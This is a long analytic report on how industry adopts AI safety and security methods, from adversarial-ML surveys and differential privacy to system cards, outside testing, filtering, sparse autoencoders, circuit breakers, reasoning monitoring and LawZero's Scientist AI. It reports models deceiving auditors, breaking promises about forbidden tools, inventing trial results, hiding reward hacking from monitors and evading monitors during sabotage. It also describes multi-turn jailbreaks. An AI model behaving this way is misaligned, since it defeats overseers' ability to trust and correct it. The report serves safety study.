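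Two years later, few practitioners had encountered such attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. About 17 per cent had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described attacks on the machine learning itself. In one case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and sabotaged the labels.

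Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an attack, expected one or had used machine learning for longer. This fits the idea that trigger events encourage adoption, although organisations that look harder for attacks will also find more. The measures included documentation and incident response plans, so an organisation could have several without using any academic defence.

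A larger survey found that researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they do in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners about who had access to their data and models. Each of the six most studied attacks was possible against at least one system, but many academic versions needed to alter more of the training data, or query the model more often, than companies would allow. Inventors of internet protocols similarly tested a design on artificial errors that hardly ever occurred on real Wi-Fi.

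For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners about why they did not deploy defences. They identified three barriers: companies gave staff little motivation or training, practitioners could not judge the risk, and employers rewarded other goals. None of these is a flaw in the defences themselves. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also reports that researchers' recommendations often fail to reach practitioners.

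More recent evidence is limited. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. They found that those with a security background worried more about these attacks.

All of these researchers relied on volunteers and mostly reached ordinary users of machine learning, such as hospitals and security firms. Their results help explain why customers did not demand safer models, but are much weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, which employ specialists in these attacks and whose chatbots face hostile users every day.

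### Differential privacy in statistics

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

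The smaller ε is, the less difference one person's record can make. Many later systems add a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows the limit to fail very rarely.

An old survey technique satisfies the definition. Suppose a company asks whether people have a certain illness, and each person's phone gives the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure about any individual, because a "yes" is only three times as likely from someone who has the illness as from someone who does not, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. But the company can estimate the total. If 20 per cent of people are ill, about 35 per cent of phones will answer "yes", and the company can calculate the first figure from the second. The typical error is almost 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 0.1 with a million.

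Large technology companies have millions of users, so the noise hardly affects their statistics. In 2014 Google added a more elaborate version to Chrome, partly to learn which home pages malicious software was setting. Úlfar Erlingsson, one of the inventors of control-flow integrity, helped design it. Apple followed in 2016, to learn which emoji and new words people typed. The companies benefited because they could collect information that users might otherwise have refused to share.

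Apple's version of differential privacy was weak. Jun Tang and colleagues reported in 2017 that its Mac software allowed a total privacy loss (ε) of up to 16 a day. Since e¹⁶ is about 9 million, the formal guarantee was close to meaningless, although the software may have leaked much less in practice than the guarantee allowed.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. Its researchers had found that they could reconstruct individual records from the published 2010 tables and correctly identify about 52 million people. Federal law requires the Bureau to keep answers confidential, and its chief scientist, John Abowd, championed the method. The method adds noise that makes almost no difference to figures for a large city but can distort those for a small village. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the Bureau from using it.

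### Why language models are harder

To train a model with differential privacy, engineers limit how far any single example can move the weights, then add random noise to every update. They would add noise to a count only once, but a language model may have a billion weights, and training adjusts them many thousands of times. Engineers can reduce the effect of the noise by averaging over more examples in each update, but this requires much more computing.

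Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the training data. Google trained the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size on about 2 trillion tokens.

The first three rows of the table give VaultGemma's scores on standard tests. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average percentage of correct claims in a model's answers.

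| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma's developers say that it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap between it and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 design and training data rather than from privacy. But the loss is still far greater than the fraction of a percentage point of error that noise adds to a statistic about a million people.

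The protection worked. Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copying. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy copied some text, but newer ones copied less, so developers have less to gain from adding it.

VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε = 2, also covers a single passage rather than a person. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. If a passage appeared seven times, the limit on the ratio of probabilities could rise from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million).

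Differential privacy spread in statistics first because the noise it adds did little harm there and the method let companies collect data they would not otherwise have had. Developers of language models already have the text they want, mostly from the web, and protecting the strangers who wrote it would mean accepting a worse model. VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, is available to anyone, but Google released it mainly to encourage research and still offers its ordinary models.

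### Two academic methods that cut costs

Companies quickly adopt academic machine learning work when it saves them money. FlashAttention and direct preference optimisation (DPO), both from Stanford researchers, are useful comparisons, although neither is a safety design in itself.

A language model compares every token in a text with every other. For 8,192 tokens this produces a table of about 67 million numbers, and moving such tables in and out of a graphics processor's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in May 2022, works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory, so it never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding. PyTorch, the most popular free software for building such models, included it in March 2023, so developers could use it by calling a standard function.

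DPO simplifies the way developers teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. In the older method, they train a second model to predict people's preferences, then use trial and error to make the chatbot score well with it. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to leave out the second model. For each question, DPO takes an answer that people preferred, y₁, and one that they rejected, y₂, and minimises

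−log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were before training. The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. The French company Mistral used DPO for a chatbot in December 2023, seven months after publication, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in April 2024.

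A developer could try either method in a few days and measure the saving, whereas the benefit of a defence is much harder to see. Free code cannot explain the difference in speed of adoption, because adversarial training, smoothing and differential privacy also had free code. The table compares all these methods on the eight conditions.

| Condition | Adversarial training and smoothing | Differential privacy in statistics | Differential privacy in language models | FlashAttention and DPO |
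|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Small for companies that saw few attacks | Yes | Small | Yes |
| Low safety cost | No, because of lost accuracy | Yes for large groups | No | Yes, they save money |
| Compatibility | Partial | Yes | Partial, because of retraining | Yes |
| Free usable code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few gatekeepers | No, many companies train image classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
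| Inside champion | Mainly in research teams | Yes | Mainly in research teams | Yes |
| Trigger event | No | For the census | No | No |
| Mandate | No | Confidentiality law, for the census | No | No |

### More defences or better translation

Researchers disagree about how to get more defences adopted. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attack research too much. Zhang counted 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited by 16 reviews, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. An attack is easier to publish because it only has to beat one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack they can think of without making the model worse.

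The ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting a paper once for each review that cites it gives totals of 787 and 563, or 1.40 to 1. Leaving out one review of attacks on image classifiers and similar models would lower the ratio to 1.10, while leaving out one on proved defences would raise it to 1.92. Even an exact ratio would not show how many defences are enough.

Zhang also sets out the opposing case, that the field needs to get better at turning existing defences into working products. On this view, companies leave defences unused because they slow a product down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, and another paper will not change that. *Landseer* (2026) adds that a company usually needs several defences at once, and that their combined effect is hard to predict. Zhang accepts that turning defences into products may be the main problem in some areas, but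 replies that private engineering does not give the field shared knowledge of what works.

The history of adversarial training doesn't fully support either side. By 2020 companies had the theory, free code and a training method that needed little compute, so much of the translation from research to practice was complete. But the protected model still made far more mistakes. Better engineering might not have removed that loss of accuracy, and more defences with the same flaw would not have helped. Differential privacy better supports the case for translation, because engineers at Google and Apple turned a definition from theoretical computer science into a working product. Using it for language models still requires research to reduce the loss in quality.

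Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies use. Zhang notes that companies may keep their defences secret, while academics publish attacks. Companies could therefore have effective defences even if few appear in the literature.

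## What frontier AI companies' own documents show they took from outside

AI companies may use more outside safety work than the research literature shows, so the documents they publish about their own models are a better place to look for it. Companies release most major models with a system card, which describes how they trained, tested and protected the model. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them.

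A company has clearly adopted an outside method if its documents answer yes to three questions:

1. Did the company use the method on a model that it released?
2. Did the method inform a decision, or operate by default?
3. Does the company credit an outside source?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score of general ability. Anthropic rebuilt this index with its own benchmark results and named Epoch as the source. It cited the trend in the scores as one reason for concluding that the model would not dramatically speed up AI research.

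### Outside testing

Some outsiders test a company's model for dangerous abilities or deception, often before its release. Apollo Research, a London group, puts models in situations where deceiving people would help them reach a goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

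METR had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its written reasoning. METR ran three tests, studied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure. It did worse than experts at open-ended research and at reasoning about concepts. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

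Anthropic says that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, so this case also passes the document test. But it based its conclusion about automated research on its employees' experience with the model and its own measures of progress. It described METR's findings only as consistent with that conclusion, much as it had for Mythos 5.

The closest documented case of an outside test changing a company's mind is from May 2025, when Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version and believed it had largely fixed the problem. The system card doesn't establish whether Anthropic would have found and fixed the problem without Apollo.

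Other companies also use outside testers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has sections on tests by Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic had the institute test Claude Opus 5's ability to attack simulated computer networks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI (2025) described its own evaluations of Grok 4, and did the same for Grok 4 Fast a month later.

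The company decides what a tester can see and may control what the tester can publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. In return, METR got access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards, neither of which was available to the public.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

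A model that was not trained on text about biological weapons should be less able to help someone make one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to remove such text before training. The researchers worked at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the words and went straight into the training data. A small language model then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. This second stage took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed words, about 8 per cent of all documents.

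O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then tried to restore the knowledge that filtering had removed by training the finished models on biology papers. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. But the attack used only about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could go much further. Filtering also gave no protection when the attacker put the missing information in the question.

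Companies had begun filtering before this study appeared in August 2025. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that month, it reported reusing the filters for hazardous material from GPT-4o, released in May 2024. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several other developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

Company documents often give little detail about filtering. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think mentions "safety filtering". A year after the study, Anthropic named its web crawler and explained how website owners could refuse it, but said only that its filtering methods included "deduplication and classification". Neither description is evidence that the company used the study's filter.

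Whatever Anthropic removed, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could still meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep some hazardous knowledge in the model, because it offers vetted life scientists a version with weaker biology safeguards. Relaxing a safeguard for one customer is easier than restoring knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database to consult, which would reduce this drawback.

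### Sparse autoencoders

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder translates it into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero. If x is the activation, the autoencoder calculates the features f and uses them to reconstruct x:

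f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training chooses the numbers in W, D, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of the features in f)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. For a sentence about San Francisco, the autoencoder might replace thousands of numbers with a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and a weak "fog" feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

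Outsiders and Anthropic employees developed the method at about the same time, so it would be misleading to credit either side alone. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, published early results in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others applied the method to small language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published a larger study a few weeks later. Cunningham then joined Anthropic and worked on extending the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

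In 2025 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. By September 2026 it was using a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that its new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in trials, but it had run no trials. The description of its activations included the phrase "inventing a narrative".

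Anthropic uses these readings to judge how far it can trust its other tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of test conversations with Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to something it did, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how this belief changed the model's behaviour, which readers need to know to interpret the tests.

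Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after finding that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders have helped one company audit its models but have not become a standard safeguard across the industry.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change a model's activations rather than just reading them, as sparse autoencoders do. In June 2024 Andy Zou and colleagues, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the start-up Gray Swan AI, proposed this method, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

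Let h₀ be an activation before this training and h the activation for the same text afterwards. The training minimises

a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × |h − h₀| on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first part therefore pushes harmful activations away from their old direction, and the second keeps harmless ones where they were. The constants a and b set how much weight each part gets. A model that begins to explain how to build a weapon should start producing nonsense, however the user phrased the request.

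O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breakers with their filter. Both stopped most ordinary attacks with little effect on general ability. Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information, but circuit breakers still worked. However, further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly removed the circuit breakers' protection. Neither method withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the information, even when the two were combined.

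The code for circuit breakers was free and the method needed only a short round of extra training, yet no leading company has clearly stated that it uses them in a released model. Doubts about the protection may be the reason. In August 2024, researchers led by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported that people who spread a harmful request over several messages got past defences of this kind more than 70 per cent of the time. Lack of contact with the companies is an unlikely reason, because one of the inventors, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board that month and leads its safety committee, and another, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI.

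Companies also had an alternative that was easier to adjust. In Fable 5.1, a small program called a probe checks the model's activations in every conversation for signs of hacking. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic can change either part without retraining Claude, and it plans to relax them for vetted security researchers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes in 2016 as a way to study neural networks. Anthropic therefore uses an academic idea by default, but it refers readers only to its own earlier work on classifiers.

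### Leaving written reasoning unpenalised

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the model may learn to cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and does nothing else. Its written reasoning often includes the plan to cheat. In an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025, a monitor with access to the reasoning caught 95 per cent of cheating, while one with access only to the model's actions caught 60 per cent. But when OpenAI penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

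Google reported a similar result in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's analysis of a small training run in which a penalty affected the model's reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common, while the features of cheating in the answers became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

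Suppose the run had begun with 1,000 cheating answers, 112 of them silent. If cheating had increased by 26 per cent, the run would have ended with 1,260, of which 459 were silent, about four times as many as at the start. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google did not use the run for a product, so the size of the effect in its released models is less certain. The company gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

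The idea came from both inside and outside the companies. Tamera Lanham argued for overseeing models through their written reasoning in 2022, before she joined Anthropic. OpenAI ran the best-known experiment, and *Scaling "Thinking"*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, covered its argument in an interview with one of Google's technical leads. In July 2025, researchers from Apollo, the AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. Google's practice passes the first two parts of the document test, but the method came at least partly from a rival company.

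Avoiding penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded internal monitors. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of the model's tool use for customers, which takes significant computing power. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is even better at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant test did not exist yet.

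### Joint work and hiring

In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The researchers came from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. They predicted that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training would favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

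*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), from the previous month, tests a related idea from evolutionary biology, that a trait can spread because it tends to occur alongside something that is rewarded. Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and flatters the user in 30 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Training then makes each correct answer twice as likely relative to each wrong one. The share of flattering answers rises from 50 to about 53 per cent, although nobody rewarded flattery. In a simple experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits spread if they tended to occur with good actions and declined if they tended to occur with bad ones.

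When employees and outsiders write a paper together, readers usually can't tell who contributed which idea. A joint paper also doesn't show that any company has used the result to train a product. Joint work is still a promising route because it lets outsiders test their ideas on models they could not otherwise modify. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a study for which OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert misbehaviour. The rate of such misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

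Outsiders who join a company can see the training process they would otherwise have to guess at, but the company then describes their work as its own in later documents. People also move the other way. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the AI Security Institute and helped write *Deep Ignorance*. A count of credited outside methods would miss both kinds of influence.

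### What the documents leave out

Companies decide what to disclose and when. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of its public promises. A Google spokesperson said the model had been tested before release, but outsiders could not read the results. The redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits many of the company's leading indicators of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied partly on information that METR could not disclose.

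Companies also differ in how much detail they publish. *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's system card, found that the card lacked many things that Anthropic includes. Anthropic will therefore appear to use more outside methods than OpenAI even if both use the same number.

Companies credit outside work unevenly, even within one document. Anthropic cites an academic dataset on decision theory that inspired one of its many behavioural measures, but names no outside source for its filtering. A company might also use circuit breakers under another name, or keep them secret so that attackers can't prepare for them. A method's absence from a company's documents is therefore only weak evidence that the company doesn't use it.

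The table applies the test to the five methods.

| Method | Used on a released model | Informs a decision or operates by default | Credits an outsider | Most likely history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Contributes to Anthropic's launch decisions | Yes | Adoption |
| Filtering training data | Yes, at several companies | By default, as part of training | No | Companies used it before *Deep Ignorance* |
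| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, at Anthropic | Helps Anthropic judge its other tests | In research papers | Parallel invention and hiring |
| Circuit breakers | No clear statement | No clear statement | No clear statement | No documented adoption |
| Unpenalised reasoning | Yes, at Google and OpenAI | By default in training | Mainly in joint research | Ideas from both sides, then joint work |

### Measuring models and changing them

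Companies adopted outside ways of measuring models more readily than outside ways of building them. Outside testing and Epoch's index pass all three parts of the test, while filtering and circuit breakers do not. xAI's 2025 safety framework also used an outside measure. It required a model to have a dishonesty rate of at most 50 per cent on MASK before release. MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

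Gray Swan grew out of the research group behind circuit breakers and runs contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, so largely the same people invented both the design and the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from Gray Swan's tests in 2025, but neither announced that it had adopted circuit breakers.

A test is easier to adopt because it doesn't change the product, and a company can ignore a result it dislikes. A company also needs outsiders for independent testing, however many experts it employs, whereas it can invent its own filter. Anthropic's motive is partly legal, since it engages outside testers under a framework it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Those laws can't be the only reason companies use outside testers, because METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in early 2023, before either law existed.

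| Condition | Outside testing | Data filtering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuit breakers | Unpenalised reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | Yes, credibility and warnings | Larger if the weights are public | Yes, for audits | Small if classifiers already work | Yes, cheating is easier to see |
| Low safety cost | Yes | Yes in computing, but some knowledge is lost | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
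| Compatibility | Yes | Only with new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free usable code | For many tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside champion | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Trigger event | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mandate | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Five methods are too few to establish a general rule, and direct preference optimisation changes how companies train models, yet it spread within months because it saved them money. The difference in adoption between methods for measuring models and methods for building them may therefore depend mostly on what a company has to give up to use them.

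A measurement also protects people only if the company acts on it. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to follow instructions to assert false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Anthropic published the result and released the model.

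## Safe-by-design AI projects under way, judged by the historical conditions

AI companies have been more willing to let outsiders test their models than to let them change how the models work. Outsiders are now proposing such changes in three projects. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for tools to prove that AI-written software does what it should. The start-up Guide Labs builds language models whose answers people can trace to named concepts. All three projects are young, so any judgement about whether companies will adopt their designs is a forecast.

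### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio first tried to persuade AI companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months. He was the lead signatory of an open letter asking for this, and the companies ignored it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* dates the work that became LawZero to the spring of 2024. LawZero (2025) announced its launch in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. It had raised about US$30 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

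Canada and Germany jointly promised LawZero much more money in September 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the amount at C$300 million (US$216 million), but LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" that sum. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The full amount would be about twice the public money Britain put into its CHERI programme.

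LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Ordinary language models learn by imitating human text, and companies then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI changes both steps because LawZero fears that the first teaches a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches it to flatter or deceive.

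The first change is to the training data, which would contain "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" instead of "the bridge is safe". The predictor would then have to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Suppose it starts at even odds, and that engineers call a bridge safe 90 per cent of the time when it is and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. The engineer's statement raises the probability to 75 per cent. The same statement from a salesman who calls every bridge safe leaves it at 50 per cent. A model that only imitated text would learn to write "the bridge is safe" in both cases.

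The second change is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, so a predictor rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to cause bank runs. Under LawZero's rules, engineers may add a forecast's outcome to the data for a later training run, but they may not use it to choose between versions of the current predictor.

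A company could use the predictor as a guard on an agent, an AI that takes actions. The guard estimates the chance p of a specified harm with and without an action, and blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set limit. A limit of 0.5 would block an action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, because the log-odds rise from −6.9 to −6.2. It would also block an action that raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million, unless the designers treat all probabilities below some floor as equal. The company would have to choose the limit and the floor carefully to avoid blocking a lot of harmless work.

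### The safety case of July 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that take many coordinated mistakes, such as helping an AI escape human control. A predictor would cause such a harm only if it wrongly predicted that a long series of harmful steps was safe. They expect very few of the predictors with about the same overall error to make exactly those mistakes. They also argue that training doesn't directly favour those few, because it never rewards the harm.

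They express this as a limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

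The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar error, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Sampling networks with random weights helps little, because they almost never predict as well as a trained network.

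Their example of a mental-health chatbot shows where the argument is most open to doubt. For 100 users to be harmed over 100 conversational turns each, a guard would have to make 10,000 wrong judgements. If each had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the same weights produce every judgement, so a guard that had learned one false rule, such as "slow persuasion is harmless", could make all 10,000 mistakes.

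The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, and inputs designed to fool it. The last omission matters most when the predictor guards another AI system, because a misbehaving agent would benefit from disguising its plans. Labelling text by its source should help, because the predictor would treat "ignore your instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection but leave the question to future work. Yet LawZero's research director, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems".

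The paper reports no experiments and sets requirements for relabelling the training data without supplying a finished method. LawZero's *Research* includes an experiment in which open models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect that researchers had disturbed their internal activations. That experiment bears on whether models might detect that they are being trained, and does not test Scientist AI. StackGuard, Rust and CHERI all had working prototypes before any large company had to decide about them, whereas LawZero has so far published a theory of Scientist AI but no prototype.

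### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a similar hope of putting a trustworthy check between a powerful AI and the world. ARIA (2024) wanted to combine scientific models with mathematical proofs. One possible use it gave was balancing Britain's electricity grid, which cost £7 billion in 2022/3. The method needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification of what must never happen, and a proof that can be checked by a simple program.

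Suppose an AI designs a controller for a reservoir that must never rise above 10 metres. In the model, rain adds at most 0.2 metres an hour. Whenever the level is above 9 metres, the controller opens a gate that drains 0.3 metres an hour. The proof shows that a level of 9 metres or below can reach at most 9.2 within an hour, and that a level between 9 and 10 falls by at least 0.1. A reservoir that starts below 10 metres therefore stays below it. Checking the proof takes only this arithmetic, however complicated the AI that designed the controller. But if a storm adds 0.5 metres in an hour, the reservoir can rise above 10 metres even though the proof is correct, because the model's limit on rainfall was wrong.

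ARIA first hoped that such demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks, but it has since given up on much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI because commercial models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on mandatory checks had become less likely. The programme moved the competition's £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

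ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It lists eight projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain about their needs, which is more market research than most outsiders do.

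This change of direction makes adoption easier. A software company can prove one small component correct and leave the rest of its product unchanged, much as Google added Rust to Android. Proofs like the one for seL4 could also take far less work with AI. The likely adopters are now makers of operating systems, chips and network equipment, and they would not have to change how anyone trains an AI.

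ARIA also expects AI companies to use the tools. Dalrymple described the companies as "eager for new, challenging tasks" on which to train their models. A program can pass a finite set of tests without being correct, but a proof has to cover every case, so proofs are a more reliable source of training rewards. That would give AI companies a commercial reason to adopt the tools, though training on proofs would also make their models more capable. The claim about what companies want comes from ARIA, and no frontier company appears to have announced that it will use ARIA's tools or Scientist AI.

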